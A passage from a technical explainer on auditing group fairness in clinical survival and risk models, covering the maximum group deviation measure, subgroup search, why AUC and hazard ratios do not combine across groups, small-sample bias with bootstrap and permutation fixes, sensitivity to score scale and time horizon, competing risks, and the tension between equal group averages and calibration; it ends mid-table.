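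Hu and Chen proposed a different way to avoid listing groups. Their training method limits the average error in every subpopulation above a minimum size. An auditor could apply the same idea to average scores. In the age example, no group with at least 10% of the people can be more than 0.18 from the overall average, because the oldest tenth average 0.43 and the youngest tenth average 0.07. However, this bound depends only on how widely the scores vary, and a good risk model spreads its scores widely. The check tests fairness only if someone limits it to groups that matter for moral or legal reasons.

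*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) handles overlap by comparing each subgroup with everyone outside it, using measures such as accuracy and sensitivity. The same comparison works for average scores. A group and the people outside it always divide the population in two, so the two-group formula applies. A group with half the people differs from the overall average by half of the gap between its average and everyone else's, and a group with 1% of the people differs by 99% of that gap. The study also used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. With 59,049 groups, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0000008 to be significant.

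### Letting the data choose the groups

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose a search that needs no list of groups. Their "unfairness tree" repeatedly splits patients where the predictions differ most from the patients' actual outcomes.

At each step the method takes each variable in turn, such as age, and sorts the patients by it. For each value of the variable, it calculates the share of all observed events and the share of all predicted events among patients up to that value. Suppose a model predicts 10 deaths among patients under 65 and 30 among older patients, but 20 die in each group. At age 65 the observed share is 50% and the predicted share is 25%. The test statistic for a variable is the largest gap between the two shares at any value, so here it is at least 0.25.

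To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the method keeps each patient's outcome and prediction together but shuffles these pairs among the patients, which breaks any link with age. Neher and Wolfson do this 500 times for each variable. If the smallest p-value is significant after a correction for the number of variables, the method splits the patients on that variable at the point where the disagreement is strongest. It then repeats the procedure within each part, and stops when no variable passes the test or after five levels of splits.

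Each split puts every patient on one side or the other, so each patient ends up in exactly one of up to 32 final groups. In simulations, the false alarm rate stayed at the intended level. Neher and Wolfson also applied the tree to six models of death after a heart attack, using patients from the GUSTO-I trial. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a bedside grade of the signs of heart failure, came up consistently.

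The test compares shares, so it finds differences between patients but misses errors common to all of them. If a model halves everyone's predicted risk, the predicted shares stay the same and the tree makes no split. Another difficulty is that doctors treat patients with high scores, so a model can seem to have overestimated a risk that treatment reduced. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare the predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

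An analyst could use the same kind of tree to search for groups with unusual average scores, by comparing each group's share of predicted events with its share of patients. That would be less useful than searching for groups whose scores disagree with outcomes, which can show doctors something they don't know. For a model that relies on blood pressure, the analyst would find that patients with dangerous blood pressure have high scores, which is what doctors want from the model.

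Small groups found by a search may not reappear in new data. Neher and Wolfson recommend checking the groups on independent patients and testing whether the pattern survives when the smallest groups are left out. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, points out that the result looks the same whether the model is sound or the analyst examined the wrong columns of the data. A non-significant difference may also mean only that the smallest group was too small for the test to detect one.

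### Why averages combine and other measures do not

The merging rule depends on the fact that the overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by the groups' shares. Statisticians call a measure with this kind of property collapsible. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) defines the term for measures that compare two sets of people, such as those with and without a treatment. Such a measure is collapsible if, for a variable unrelated to the treatment, its value for everyone equals the average of its values within each level of that variable.

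The difference between two risks can be averaged across groups to get the difference for the whole population. In *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), a treatment changes the risk by −0.078 in one half of a population and by −0.369 in the other, and the average, −0.224, is also the value for the whole population. Ratios of risks generally don't have this property. Suppose women and men have the same mix of ages, half younger and half older. Younger women have an average score of 0.02 and younger men 0.01, a ratio of 2. Older women and older men both average 0.40, a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 1.5, but women overall average 0.21 and men 0.205, a ratio of only 1.02. The differences are 0.01 for younger people and 0 for older people, and their average, 0.005, equals the overall difference. Keya and colleagues' F_ε still follows the merging rule because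 it is computed from group averages, which can themselves be averaged, weighted by group size, to get the average for a merged group.

*Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* shows that the hazard ratio for a whole population can also differ from the ratio shared by all its subgroups. Suppose living alone doubles the hazard of entering a nursing home for both frail and robust people. Frail people who live alone enter homes soonest, so the people living alone who remain at risk are increasingly robust. The hazard ratio for everyone then falls below 2, although it is 2 in both subgroups.

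*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes performance measures that have a value for each person from those that need pairs of people. The Brier score's value for each person is the squared error, so the overall score is the weighted average of the group scores. The concordance index needs pairs. With a yes-or-no outcome, each pair is one person who had the event and one who did not, and many papers call the index the AUC or AUROC.

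An example shows what can go wrong. In one group of 100 people, everybody has a risk of 0.10, and 10 have the event. In another group of 100, everybody has a risk of 0.40, and 40 have it. Within each group all scores are tied, so the index is 0.5. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a formula for combining the groups, which adds pairs from different groups to the pairs within each one:

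| The person who had the event is in | The person who did not is in | Share of all pairs | Share in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 0.08 | 0 |

The overall index is 0.06 + 0.16 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.70. Both groups are 0.20 below the overall value, which can't happen with averages when the groups partition the population. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) has a similar example from maps, with an index of 0.73 for a whole region and 0.47 and 0.50 for its two parts. According to *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), a model can also rank people well inside every group but worse overall, because its scores aren't comparable across groups.

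Merging groups can therefore create a disparity in the index where there was none. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before its release, measures the difference between the highest and lowest index among groups based on a demographic attribute. If we add a third group in which everyone has a risk of 0.25, its index is also 0.5, so the difference among the three groups is 0. Merging the first two groups gives them a joint index of 0.70 and raises the difference to 0.20.

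*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) gives an identity that helps explain why. The index can be written as an average over people in which each person with the event contributes their percentile rank in the whole test set. These overall percentiles change whenever the mix of people changes. In the example, everyone in the second group is at the 75th percentile overall, counting ties as half, but at the 50th within their own group.

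For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing the index across groups can mislead. They also measure how often people in one group who have the event rank above people in the other groups who don't. Those are the pairs that matter for a single waiting list like Maryland's. In the example, the 10 people in the first group who have the event all rank below the 60 people in the second group who don't.

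## Chance differences in small groups

The more groups an analyst uses, the fewer people each contains, and the average of a small group's scores depends heavily on who happens to be in it. F_G can therefore be well above zero even when the model treats the groups alike.

Whether chance differences matter depends on what F_G is used for. If Maryland scored everyone on its registry and asked how far any group's average was from the overall average, F_G would give the exact answer for those people, with no sampling error. But if a hospital computes F_G on 500 test patients to learn how the model will score thousands of future patients, the result is only an estimate. Keya and colleagues had the second use in mind, since they defined the measure with expected values.

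### Why the maximum comes out too high

A group's average score in a random sample is as likely to be too high as too low, and over many samples the errors cancel. Taking absolute values stops them from cancelling. If a group's true deviation is zero and two samples give deviations of +0.02 and −0.02, the absolute deviation is 0.02 in both.

Chance makes the estimated gap between two groups too large on average, and this bias is largest when the true gap is near zero. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) calculate the bias for the gap in a classifier's error rates between a group of 500 people and a group of 2,000. When both groups have a true rate of 50%, the estimated gap averages 1.99 percentage points. When the true rates are 50% and 55%, the estimate is only 0.04 points too high on average, because the group with the higher true rate rarely has the lower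 rate in the sample.

Taking the largest absolute deviation across groups adds to the bias, because it tends to pick out the groups with the most unusual samples. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* proves that this maximum is too high on average. In its simulations of 5,000 people, the error grew with the number of groups.

Suppose 500 people have scores with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the groups do not differ in the population. With two groups of 250, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2/250), or 0.013. The average size of the gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.011. F_G is half the size of the gap, so it averages about 0.005.

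With twenty groups of 25, each group average has a standard deviation of 0.15/√25, or 0.03. The group average furthest from the population average is, on average, a little over two standard deviations away, so F_G averages about 0.06.

A general formula shows how this grows. For K groups of n people whose scores have standard deviation σ, the average F_G due to chance is at most about:

σ · √(2 ln(2K) / n)

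It comes from a theorem in the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) about the largest of several random quantities. The 2K appears because each absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so K absolute values involve 2K numbers. The theorem does not require the quantities to be independent, and the deviations here are not, because they must balance out to zero.

| Groups | People in each | Average F_G from chance alone | Value of the formula |
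|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.063 | 0.081 |

The formula is three times too high for two groups but much closer for twenty. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), the bound is nearly sharp for many independent normal variables. Quadrupling the number of people in each group halves the part of F_G that is due to chance.

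An auditor who allowed deviations of up to 0.05 would fail this perfectly fair model more than 80% of the time with twenty groups, and almost never with two. The same problem distorts comparisons between attributes. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* gives the example of a model compared across 15 age groups and 40 languages, which would seem to vary more by language than by age even if the true variation were the same.

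Chance differences are larger when the groups are unequal in size. If the 500 people are divided into groups of 480 and 20, F_G averages 0.026, five times its average with an even split.

Repeating the audit doesn't remove the bias. In Ceross and Zhu's example, replacing the model that has no gap with the one that has a 5-point gap raises the estimated gap by only 3.05 points on average, because the audit overestimates the first model's gap. Averaging over ten periods reduces the random variation to about a third, but the estimated increase still averages 3.05 points, so an auditor would become more confident in a figure that is too low.

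### Bootstrap intervals

The usual way to show uncertainty is the bootstrap. The analyst draws people at random from each group, with replacement, until the new group is as large as the original, then computes F_G on the new sample. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the analyst takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, called a percentile interval.

An interval taken directly from the resamples can be badly wrong for a maximum of absolute deviations. The test set's group averages already contain chance errors, and resampling adds more errors of about the same size. The variance of the noise roughly doubles, so its standard deviation rises by a factor of about 1.4. In the example with twenty groups, the true maximum is 0, but it is about 0.06 in the test set and about 0.09 in the resamples, so the interval would lie entirely above the true value.

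*De-biasing "bias" measurement* tested such intervals for a related summary, the variance between group results. With 5,000 people in 100 groups that were truly equal, the 95% intervals contained the true variance in none of 1,000 simulations. The paper then corrected the estimate by subtracting the noise due to the original sample and the noise due to resampling, and the intervals contained the true variance 99.7% of the time. The correction works only for the variance, which doesn't show which group is furthest from the rest.

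Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, explain that the standard bootstrap fails for a fair model because the measure's true value is 0, the lowest it can take. They use smaller resamples and rescale the results. In their simulations of a nearly fair model, only one of three ways of building the confidence interval came close to the intended coverage at smaller sample sizes.

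Another option is the "basic" interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the estimate. If F_G is 0.06 and the percentile interval runs from 0.06 to 0.12, the basic interval runs from 0 to 0.06. This looks better here, but it isn't a safe general fix. Ceross and Zhu compared the two methods in 2,000 simulated audits of whether updating a model had changed its gaps in error rates. Switching from percentile to basic intervals raised the number of correct definite conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43 and lowered the share of intervals containing the true value from 92.2% to 84.6%.

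Putting a 95% interval around each group average is easier, and the average has no upward bias. For a group of 25 in the example, the interval is the average plus or minus about 0.06 (1.96 × 0.03). With twenty groups, however, there is about a 64% chance that at least one interval does not contain the true value.

Statisticians solved that problem for industrial quality control with analysis of means, a method that compares each group mean with the overall mean. According to SAS's software manual *The ANOM Procedure*, Laplace studied the approach in 1827, and later work supplied exact limits for groups of equal and unequal sizes. JMP's *Comparisons with Overall Average* explains that the limits control the chance of any false alarm across all the comparisons. Pallmann and Hothorn's *Analysis of means (ANOM)* provides free software for the method.

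When groups are equal in size, analysis of means is a significance test for F_G. In the example, at least one group falls outside the 5% limits when F_G exceeds about 0.013 for two groups or about 0.09 for twenty. The standard version assumes normally distributed data with equal spread in every group, and risk scores often meet neither condition.

### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation baseline needs fewer assumptions. The analyst shuffles the group labels, leaves the scores unchanged and recomputes F_G. Shuffling preserves the group sizes and the overall average but removes any link between group and score. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst can see what values chance produces with these scores and group sizes. *FairLogue* (2026) describes a toolkit that does this for clinical models, using differences in error rates between intersectional groups.

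If the shuffled values average 0.063 and the observed F_G is 0.065, there is no reason to suspect the model. If only 1% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed F_G, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Subtracting the average shuffled value from the measured deviation gives too low an estimate of the true deviation when a real difference exists, because the upward bias shrinks as the true difference grows.

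Shuffling also tests a stricter condition than equal averages, because it tests whether the groups' scores have the same distribution (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*). Suppose a group of 450 people and a group of 50 have the same true average, but the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the large group and 0.25 in the small one. The small group's average is very noisy, but shuffling spreads its extreme scores over both groups. The shuffled gaps therefore vary much too little, with a standard deviation of 0.014 instead of the true 0.035. A test meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 45%. If the large group had the wider spread, the test would almost never give a false alarm, but it would also miss real differences.

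As a remedy, DiCiccio and colleagues divide the gap by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle, and calculate that standard error from each group's own spread. The analyst can do the same for F_G by dividing each group's deviation by its standard error before taking the maximum. The test is then valid in large samples, but the group with the largest standardized deviation may not be the one that determines F_G.

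In large datasets, significance tests can also flag gaps too small to matter. On a registry of 23,461 people split into two equal groups, with the same spread of scores as before, an F_G of 0.002 would be significant, but no one would change a programme over a fifth of a percentage point. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a gap exceeds an allowable limit fixed in advance.

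Wastvedt and colleagues built such a limit into the shuffling test. Their "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the observed measure exceeds the shuffled one by more than the limit. A low u-value is evidence that the model is fair enough, so an auditor can't pass a model just because the test set was too small to detect unfairness. The researchers applied the test, with a limit of 0.1, to a hospital system's COVID-19 risk model and compared error rates among six groups defined by age and race. The u-values for the average and maximum differences were both large, which indicated unfairness, mostly between older and younger patients.

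### Minimum group sizes

Many analysts leave out groups below a minimum size or merge them with others, which can only lower F_G. The minimum size depends on the precision required. With a standard deviation of 0.15, an interval of ±0.02 around a group's average takes about 216 people, and an interval of ±0.01 takes about 864. Rules of thumb such as 30 people are far below this, since a group of 30 has an interval of about ±0.05.

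For yes-or-no decisions, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence. If a programme turns down 90% of people overall, a group in which everyone is turned down needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A fair programme would turn down all 35 by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025). Small groups are therefore hardest to check in programmes that accept few people, like Maryland's.

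A minimum group size excludes people in smaller groups, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* warns that this can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. In a widely used dataset of American incomes, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. Wastvedt and colleagues had too few younger Black patients to calculate an interval for the share of high-risk patients in that group that their model missed.

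*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead proposes keeping every group but counting only the part of its disparity that chance can't explain. This "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If a group of 25 is 0.10 above the average with an interval of ±0.06, its excess is 0.04. If it is 0.05 above, its excess is 0 because the interval includes zero. This keeps noise from determining the maximum disparity, but a real difference of 0.05 in a group of 25 would usually count as 0.

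A hospital can often avoid the problem by scoring more patients, since F_G can be calculated without outcomes. It is best to leave out the patients used to train the model, because an overfitted model's scores for them follow their own outcomes too closely.

### Pooling across groups

Instead of discarding small groups, a statistician can use the other groups to steady their averages. The simplest model assumes that the true group averages are scattered around the overall average with some standard deviation τ. The best estimate of a group's deviation is then its observed deviation multiplied by:

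w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose τ is 0.03 and σ is 0.15. For a group of 25, σ²/n is 0.0009, which equals τ², so w is 0.5 and an observed deviation of 0.10 becomes 0.05. For a group of 250, w is 0.91 and the same deviation becomes 0.091. The analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance of the group averages. In the example with no true differences, this estimate would be close to zero, and pooling would remove nearly all the apparent deviations.

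Researchers use this approach, called shrinkage, to estimate treatment effects in subgroups of a clinical trial. Evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that it can predict better than separate estimates for each subgroup, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026).

In an audit, though, shrinkage can hide the differences the auditor is looking for. If a group of 25 truly differs from the population average by 0.10, the pooled estimate will show a difference of 0.05 on average. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test results, found that pulling very small groups towards the common mean increased the error when those groups differed from the ones they borrowed from, and that the standard pooled estimates were overconfident. An auditor who pools should therefore publish the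 raw averages as well.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, also share information across groups and add outside data on people's characteristics and group membership, but not on outcomes or predictions.

### What to publish beside the maximum

The clearest protection against misreading F_G is a table with the size, average and interval of every group. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing medical models, attaches a confidence interval to each group's result as a matter of course. For the earlier example with three groups, assuming a standard deviation of 0.15 within each, the table would be:

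| Group | People | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.10 | 0.087 to 0.113 |
| B | 300 | 0.14 | 0.123 to 0.157 |
| C | 200 | 0.22 | 0.199 to 0.241 |

F_G is 0.084, and shuffling the labels would give about 0.01 on average, so chance doesn't plausibly explain group C's high scores. If group C had 10 people instead of 200, its interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.31, and a reader could see that its average might be close to group B's.

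The table also helps when a model changes. Ceross and Zhu recommend group-specific results because a performance gap can shrink when the model gets worse for one group. Similarly, F_G would fall if a new model simply gave everyone in group C lower scores, and the group averages would show why.

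## How the score's scale and time horizon change the result

In the table for groups A, B and C, an F_G of 0.084 means 8.4 percentage points of risk, because the scores are probabilities. If the model expressed the same risks on a scale from 0 to 100, F_G would be 8.4. F_G has the same units as the score, so its value means little unless the reader knows whether the score is a probability or a partial hazard.

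Published results show how much the scale can matter. In 2022 Hu and Chen reported an F_G of 3.03 for a Cox model of death on the blood test data, with patients divided at age 65. In their 2024 version the value is 0.191. The concordance index (0.8032) and the Brier score (0.1739) are the same in both, so both values evidently describe the same model. The first value comes from partial hazards, as an F_G of 3 is impossible for a probability. The second presumably comes from survival probabilities.

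### Shrinking the coefficients

Hu and Chen warn that multiplying all of a Cox model's coefficients by a positive constant below 1 can make the model look fairer. The order of the patients and the concordance index stay the same, but the predicted survival probabilities change, which affects the Brier score.

Suppose a test set has two equal groups, people aged 60 and people aged 80. The model gives age a weight of 0.1 per year and counts age from 60, so the log partial hazards are 0 and 2. The partial hazards are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.39, their average is 4.19, and F_G is 3.19. Halving the weight gives log partial hazards of 0 and 1 and partial hazards of 1 and 2.72. F_G drops to 0.86, although the model still ranks every 80-year-old above every 60-year-old.

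The shrunken model loses accuracy in its predicted risks. If 90% of people with a partial hazard of 1 remain event-free for the first year, the original model gives the two groups risks of 10% and 54%, while the shrunken model gives 10% and 25%. If the original risks were correct, the Brier score rises from 0.169 to 0.212. The modeller can hide much of this loss by re-estimating the baseline hazard so that the average risk is correct again. The risks are then about 20% and 45%, and the Brier score is 0.178.

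### Moving the zero point

Halving the weight changes the model's predictions, but F_G can change even when the predictions stay the same. If the model counts age from 70 instead of 60, every log partial hazard falls by 1. The two groups now have log partial hazards of −1 and 1 and partial hazards of 0.37 and 2.72, so F_G is 1.18 instead of 3.19. The predicted survival probabilities stay the same because the baseline hazard rises by a factor of exp(1), which cancels the shift. If the model counted age from birth, the partial hazards would be about 403 and 2,981, and F_G would be about 1,289.

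Training can't settle which zero point is right, because the Cox method uses only ratios of partial hazards and a constant factor cancels.

| Version of the model | F_G on partial hazards | Log-ratio measure | One-year risks | F_G on one-year risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age counted from 60 | 3.19 | 2 | 10%, 54% | 0.22 |
| Age counted from 70 | 1.18 | 2 | 10%, 54% | 0.22 |
| Age counted from 60, weight halved | 0.86 | 1 | 10%, 25% | 0.07 |

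Keya and colleagues' log-ratio measure compares group averages by division, so the constant cancels there too, and the measure changes only when the weight is halved, not when the starting age shifts. The same is true of F_G divided by the overall average, which is 0.76 for both starting ages and 0.46 after the weight is halved.

Using probabilities removes the zero-point problem, but F_G still falls when the coefficients shrink. This drop at least reflects a real change, since the model now predicts more similar risks for the two groups. But F_G doesn't measure whether those risks are accurate on any scale, and a fairness penalty in training can reward the same shrinkage.

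Neural-network versions of the Cox model are especially vulnerable to the zero-point problem because training does not fix the general level of their output. Hu and Chen trained one ten times on the blood test data. F_G averaged 4.66 with a standard deviation of 1.92, while the concordance index stayed close to 0.807 in every run. The log-ratio measure averaged 2.88 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Changes in the general output level between runs would produce this pattern.

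Drift can also make one model look far fairer than another. When the researchers added a penalty for treating similar patients differently, F_G on partial hazards fell from 4.66 to 0.12. The log-ratio measure fell only from 2.88 to 2.51, and the concordance index did not fall. In the 2024 tables, almost identical versions of these two models have F_G values of 0.192 and 0.184, so on that scale the penalty hardly reduced the difference between age groups.

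### A few very high hazards

Another weakness of averaging partial hazards is that the averages have no upper limit. Suppose everyone in one group has a partial hazard of 4. In another group, 90% of people have a partial hazard of 1 and 10% have one of 41, so the average is 5. By this measure the second group is at higher risk. But with the same baseline as before, the average one-year risk is 34% in the first group and 19% in the second.

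The reversal happens because a person with a partial hazard of 41 already has a 99% risk of having the event within the year. Raising the partial hazard to 80 would add almost nothing to that risk but would increase the group's average partial hazard from 5 to 8.9. An analyst who used partial hazards to find the group that most needs help would pick the wrong group here.

### Measuring the deviation at a chosen time

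Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) objected in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* that Keya and colleagues' measures suit only models like Cox's, which give each person a single number, and so exclude most machine learning models. The time-dependent version, F_G(t), avoids this limitation by averaging people's predicted probabilities of surviving beyond a time t.

The value of F_G(t) depends on the time t chosen. Suppose two groups of equal size have constant hazards of 0.01 and 0.03 a year. Their survival probabilities are exp(−0.01·t) and exp(−0.03·t), and F_G(t) is half the difference between them.

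| Years | Surviving, hazard 0.01 | Surviving, hazard 0.03 | F_G(t) | Ratio of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.01 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 74.1% | 0.08 | 2.72 |
| 50 | 60.7% | 22.3% | 0.19 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.07 | 1.15 |

One group has three times the hazard of the other at all times, but the gap F_G(t) depends on the time horizon. It is tiny at one year, when almost everyone in both groups is alive. It is widest at about 55 years, and by 200 years, when almost everyone is dead, it is closing again. The gap is nineteen times higher at 50 years than at one year. The ratio of the risks also changes, starting near 3 and falling towards 1, so an analyst who prefers ratios still has to choose a time.

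No one lives two hundred years, but the same values appear much sooner in seriously ill patients. With hazards of 0.1 and 0.3 a year, F_G(t) is 0.01 after five weeks, 0.08 after one year, 0.19 after five years and 0.07 after twenty. A one-year horizon is therefore short for healthy 50-year-olds and fairly long for patients in intensive care, and a difference in F_G(1) between these two populations would mostly reflect how ill the patients are.

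The curves can also cross. Suppose everyone in one group has a hazard of 0.05 per year, while in the other group half the people are frail, with a hazard of 0.2, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.01. The mixed group has lower average survival at first because the frail people die early. After about 16 years the averages are equal and F_G(t) is zero. By year 30, 37% of the mixed group is alive, compared with 22% of the other group. An auditor who looked only at year 16 would miss both the earlier and the later differences.

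One response is to combine the values over time, as Zhao and Ng do when they adjust a model. The length of follow-up still affects the result, though. In the example with constant hazards, F_G(t) averages 0.04 over the first ten years and 0.13 over the first fifty. Adding up the gap between the two survival curves over ten years, instead of averaging it, gives 0.88. This is how many more event-free years the average person in the low-hazard group can expect in that decade than the average person in the high-hazard group.

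For their outcome-based measures, Hu and Chen average the results at three times, when a quarter, half and three quarters of the observed times in the test data have passed. This avoids choosing a horizon by hand, but makes the times depend on how long a study followed its patients. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) keeps the whole curve. In its example of deaths after intensive care, it tries to explain how racial differences in survival develop over time, rather than differences in mortality within a fixed window.

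A single time horizon is easier to act on. Sonabend and colleagues accept that checking fairness at a fixed horizon can work if that horizon exactly matches when decisions are made, but they say it generally doesn't.

### Events that prevent the one of interest

Even a probability at a sensible time horizon can be wrong in a way that affects groups unequally. A person who dies at home can never enter a nursing home, so death is a competing event, as it was in the Belgian study. Many modellers treat these deaths as censoring, as if the people who died were still at risk but no longer observed. The model then estimates how many people would enter a nursing home if nobody died first, which is higher than the number who will.

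Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, measured the error as the inflated risk minus the true risk, divided by the inflated risk. They proved that this error equals the probability that the competing event comes first, among people who would otherwise have had the event of interest by time t. The difference in error between two groups is therefore the difference in this probability.

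The table applies this to three hypothetical groups over ten years, with constant yearly hazards and independent causes.

| Group | Hazard of admission | Hazard of death | Risk if deaths count as censoring | True risk | Error as a share of the inflated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.03 | 0.02 | 25.9% | 23.6% | 9% |
| Older, same admission hazard | 0.03 | 0.10 | 25.9% | 16.8% | 35% |
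| Older, double admission hazard | 0.06 | 0.10 | 45.1% | 29.9% | 34% |

Counting deaths as censoring can raise or lower F_G. In a test set split equally between a younger and an older group with the same admission hazard, F_G is 0 with this error and 0.034 when the model handles deaths properly. If the older group's admission hazard is double the younger group's, F_G is 0.096 with the error and 0.032 without it.

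Jeanselme and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring competing deaths on 4,434 patients from the Framingham Heart Study, followed for more than 20 years. They predicted cardiovascular disease and treated death from another cause as the competing event. Among patients aged 50 or over, 25.6% died of another cause, compared with 11.0% of younger patients. The researchers trained the same type of neural network with and without accounting for competing deaths, then applied a US guideline that recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. With the competing-risk model, 1.8% of the population avoided unnecessary treatment, while the share of patients who went untreated despite being at risk rose by 0.2%. Ignoring competing deaths increased the risk of overtreatment 3.5 times as much for men as for women.

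The theory can't explain all of that last difference, because deaths from other causes were only slightly more common among men (18.9%) than women (16.8%), a difference the researchers call non-significant. Men had far more cardiovascular disease, so more of them were probably close to the 10% cut-off, where a small error changes the treatment. Modelling deaths properly narrowed the gap in accuracy (Brier score) between the age groups at one year, but at five and ten years the improvement was no larger than its variation between test samples.

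Ranking is a poor check for this mistake. At ten years the concordance index was 0.830 with competing deaths and 0.829 without them. In the researchers' simulations, more flexible models made the same error as simple ones, because the error comes from how the data record the deaths. They suggest correcting existing scores by multiplying each risk by the probability that no competing event comes first. For the older group with the same admission hazard, that gives 25.9% × 0.65, or 16.8%, the true risk.

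The correction lowers the scores of people who are likely to die soon, which a programme like Maryland's might not want. These people would move down the waiting list, though they may need help at home as much as anyone. The state would have to decide whether to prevent as many admissions as possible or to help the people in the worst health. F_G will differ between the corrected and uncorrected scores, and neither value is wrong if the score matches the state's aim.

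### Choosing and stating the scale

It is safest to compute F_G on the probability of a named event by a stated time, accounting properly for competing events. The time horizon should match the decision the score informs. Ten years suits cholesterol-lowering drugs because the guideline uses ten-year risk. A three-year risk is more natural for Maryland's registry, which would take nearly three years to work through. The horizon also has to fall within the data's follow-up period, so a study that followed people for five years can't support a ten-year prediction.

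An auditor should fix the horizon before seeing results. In the example with constant hazards, the model would pass a limit of 0.05 at one year and fail it at ten. If doctors use the same score for several decisions, the auditor can report F_G(t) at each relevant time or plot the whole curve.

When a published Cox model gives partial hazards but no baseline survival, an analyst can't compute probabilities, so the log-ratio measure is better for comparing models, as long as the coefficients haven't been shrunk. A complete statement of the result might read: "For the predicted three-year risk of nursing-home admission, with death as a competing event, the maximum group deviation across three age groups is 0.03."

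## Why equal averages conflict with calibration when outcome rates differ

F_G for the three-year risk of nursing-home admission could be 0.03 because older people really do enter nursing homes more often than younger people, or because the model overstates older people's risk. A short calculation comparing predictions with outcomes can separate these two sources. The same comparison leads to the main objection to equal group averages. When outcome rates differ between groups, a model can have equal averages only if its average prediction is wrong for at least one group.

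### Splitting a group's deviation in two

Let ȳ_g be the outcome rate of group g and ȳ the outcome rate of the whole test set. A group's average calibration error is its average prediction minus its outcome rate:

e_g = s̄_g − ȳ_g

The same difference for the whole test set is e = s̄ − ȳ. Writing each average prediction as an outcome rate plus an error, and subtracting, gives:

s̄_g − s̄ = (ȳ_g − ȳ) + (e_g − e)

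The deviation of a group's average score from the population average equals the deviation of its outcome rate plus the deviation of its calibration error. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model that predicts probabilities. If some outcomes are censored, the analyst has to estimate the outcome rates first.

Suppose 136 of the 1,000 people in the earlier three-group example enter a nursing home within the year, as the model predicted overall, but the admissions are spread differently from the predictions:

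| Group | Average prediction | Outcome rate | Deviation of outcome rate | Calibration error | Deviation of average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.056 | +0.02 | −0.036 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.14 | +0.004 | 0 | +0.004 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.27 | +0.134 | −0.05 | +0.084 |

The model understates group C's risk by five percentage points, though someone who saw only the F_G of 0.084 might think its predictions for the group were too high. Correcting this understatement would raise F_G to 0.134.

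When a group is calibrated at every score, its scores add up to its number of events, so its average score equals its outcome rate. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) includes this step in a proof. If the model is calibrated in every group, all the errors are therefore zero, and F_G equals the largest deviation of any group's outcome rate from the population's rate.

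If F_G is zero, the left-hand side of the identity is zero for every group, so differences in calibration error between groups must exactly offset differences in their outcome rates. If the overall average prediction is correct, a group whose outcome rate is ten points above average gets predictions that are ten points too low on average. Allowing a nonzero F_G reduces the required error, but in the example, a limit of 0.05 would still cap group C's average prediction at 0.186, and the model would understate the group's risk by at least 0.084.

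How much this matters depends on the outcome rates. Pfohl and colleagues list them for 198,644 adults who stayed in Stanford's hospitals, which makes it possible to work out the F_G of a model that was calibrated in every group:

| Outcome | Six age bands | Sex | Five categories of race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
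| Readmission within 30 days | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

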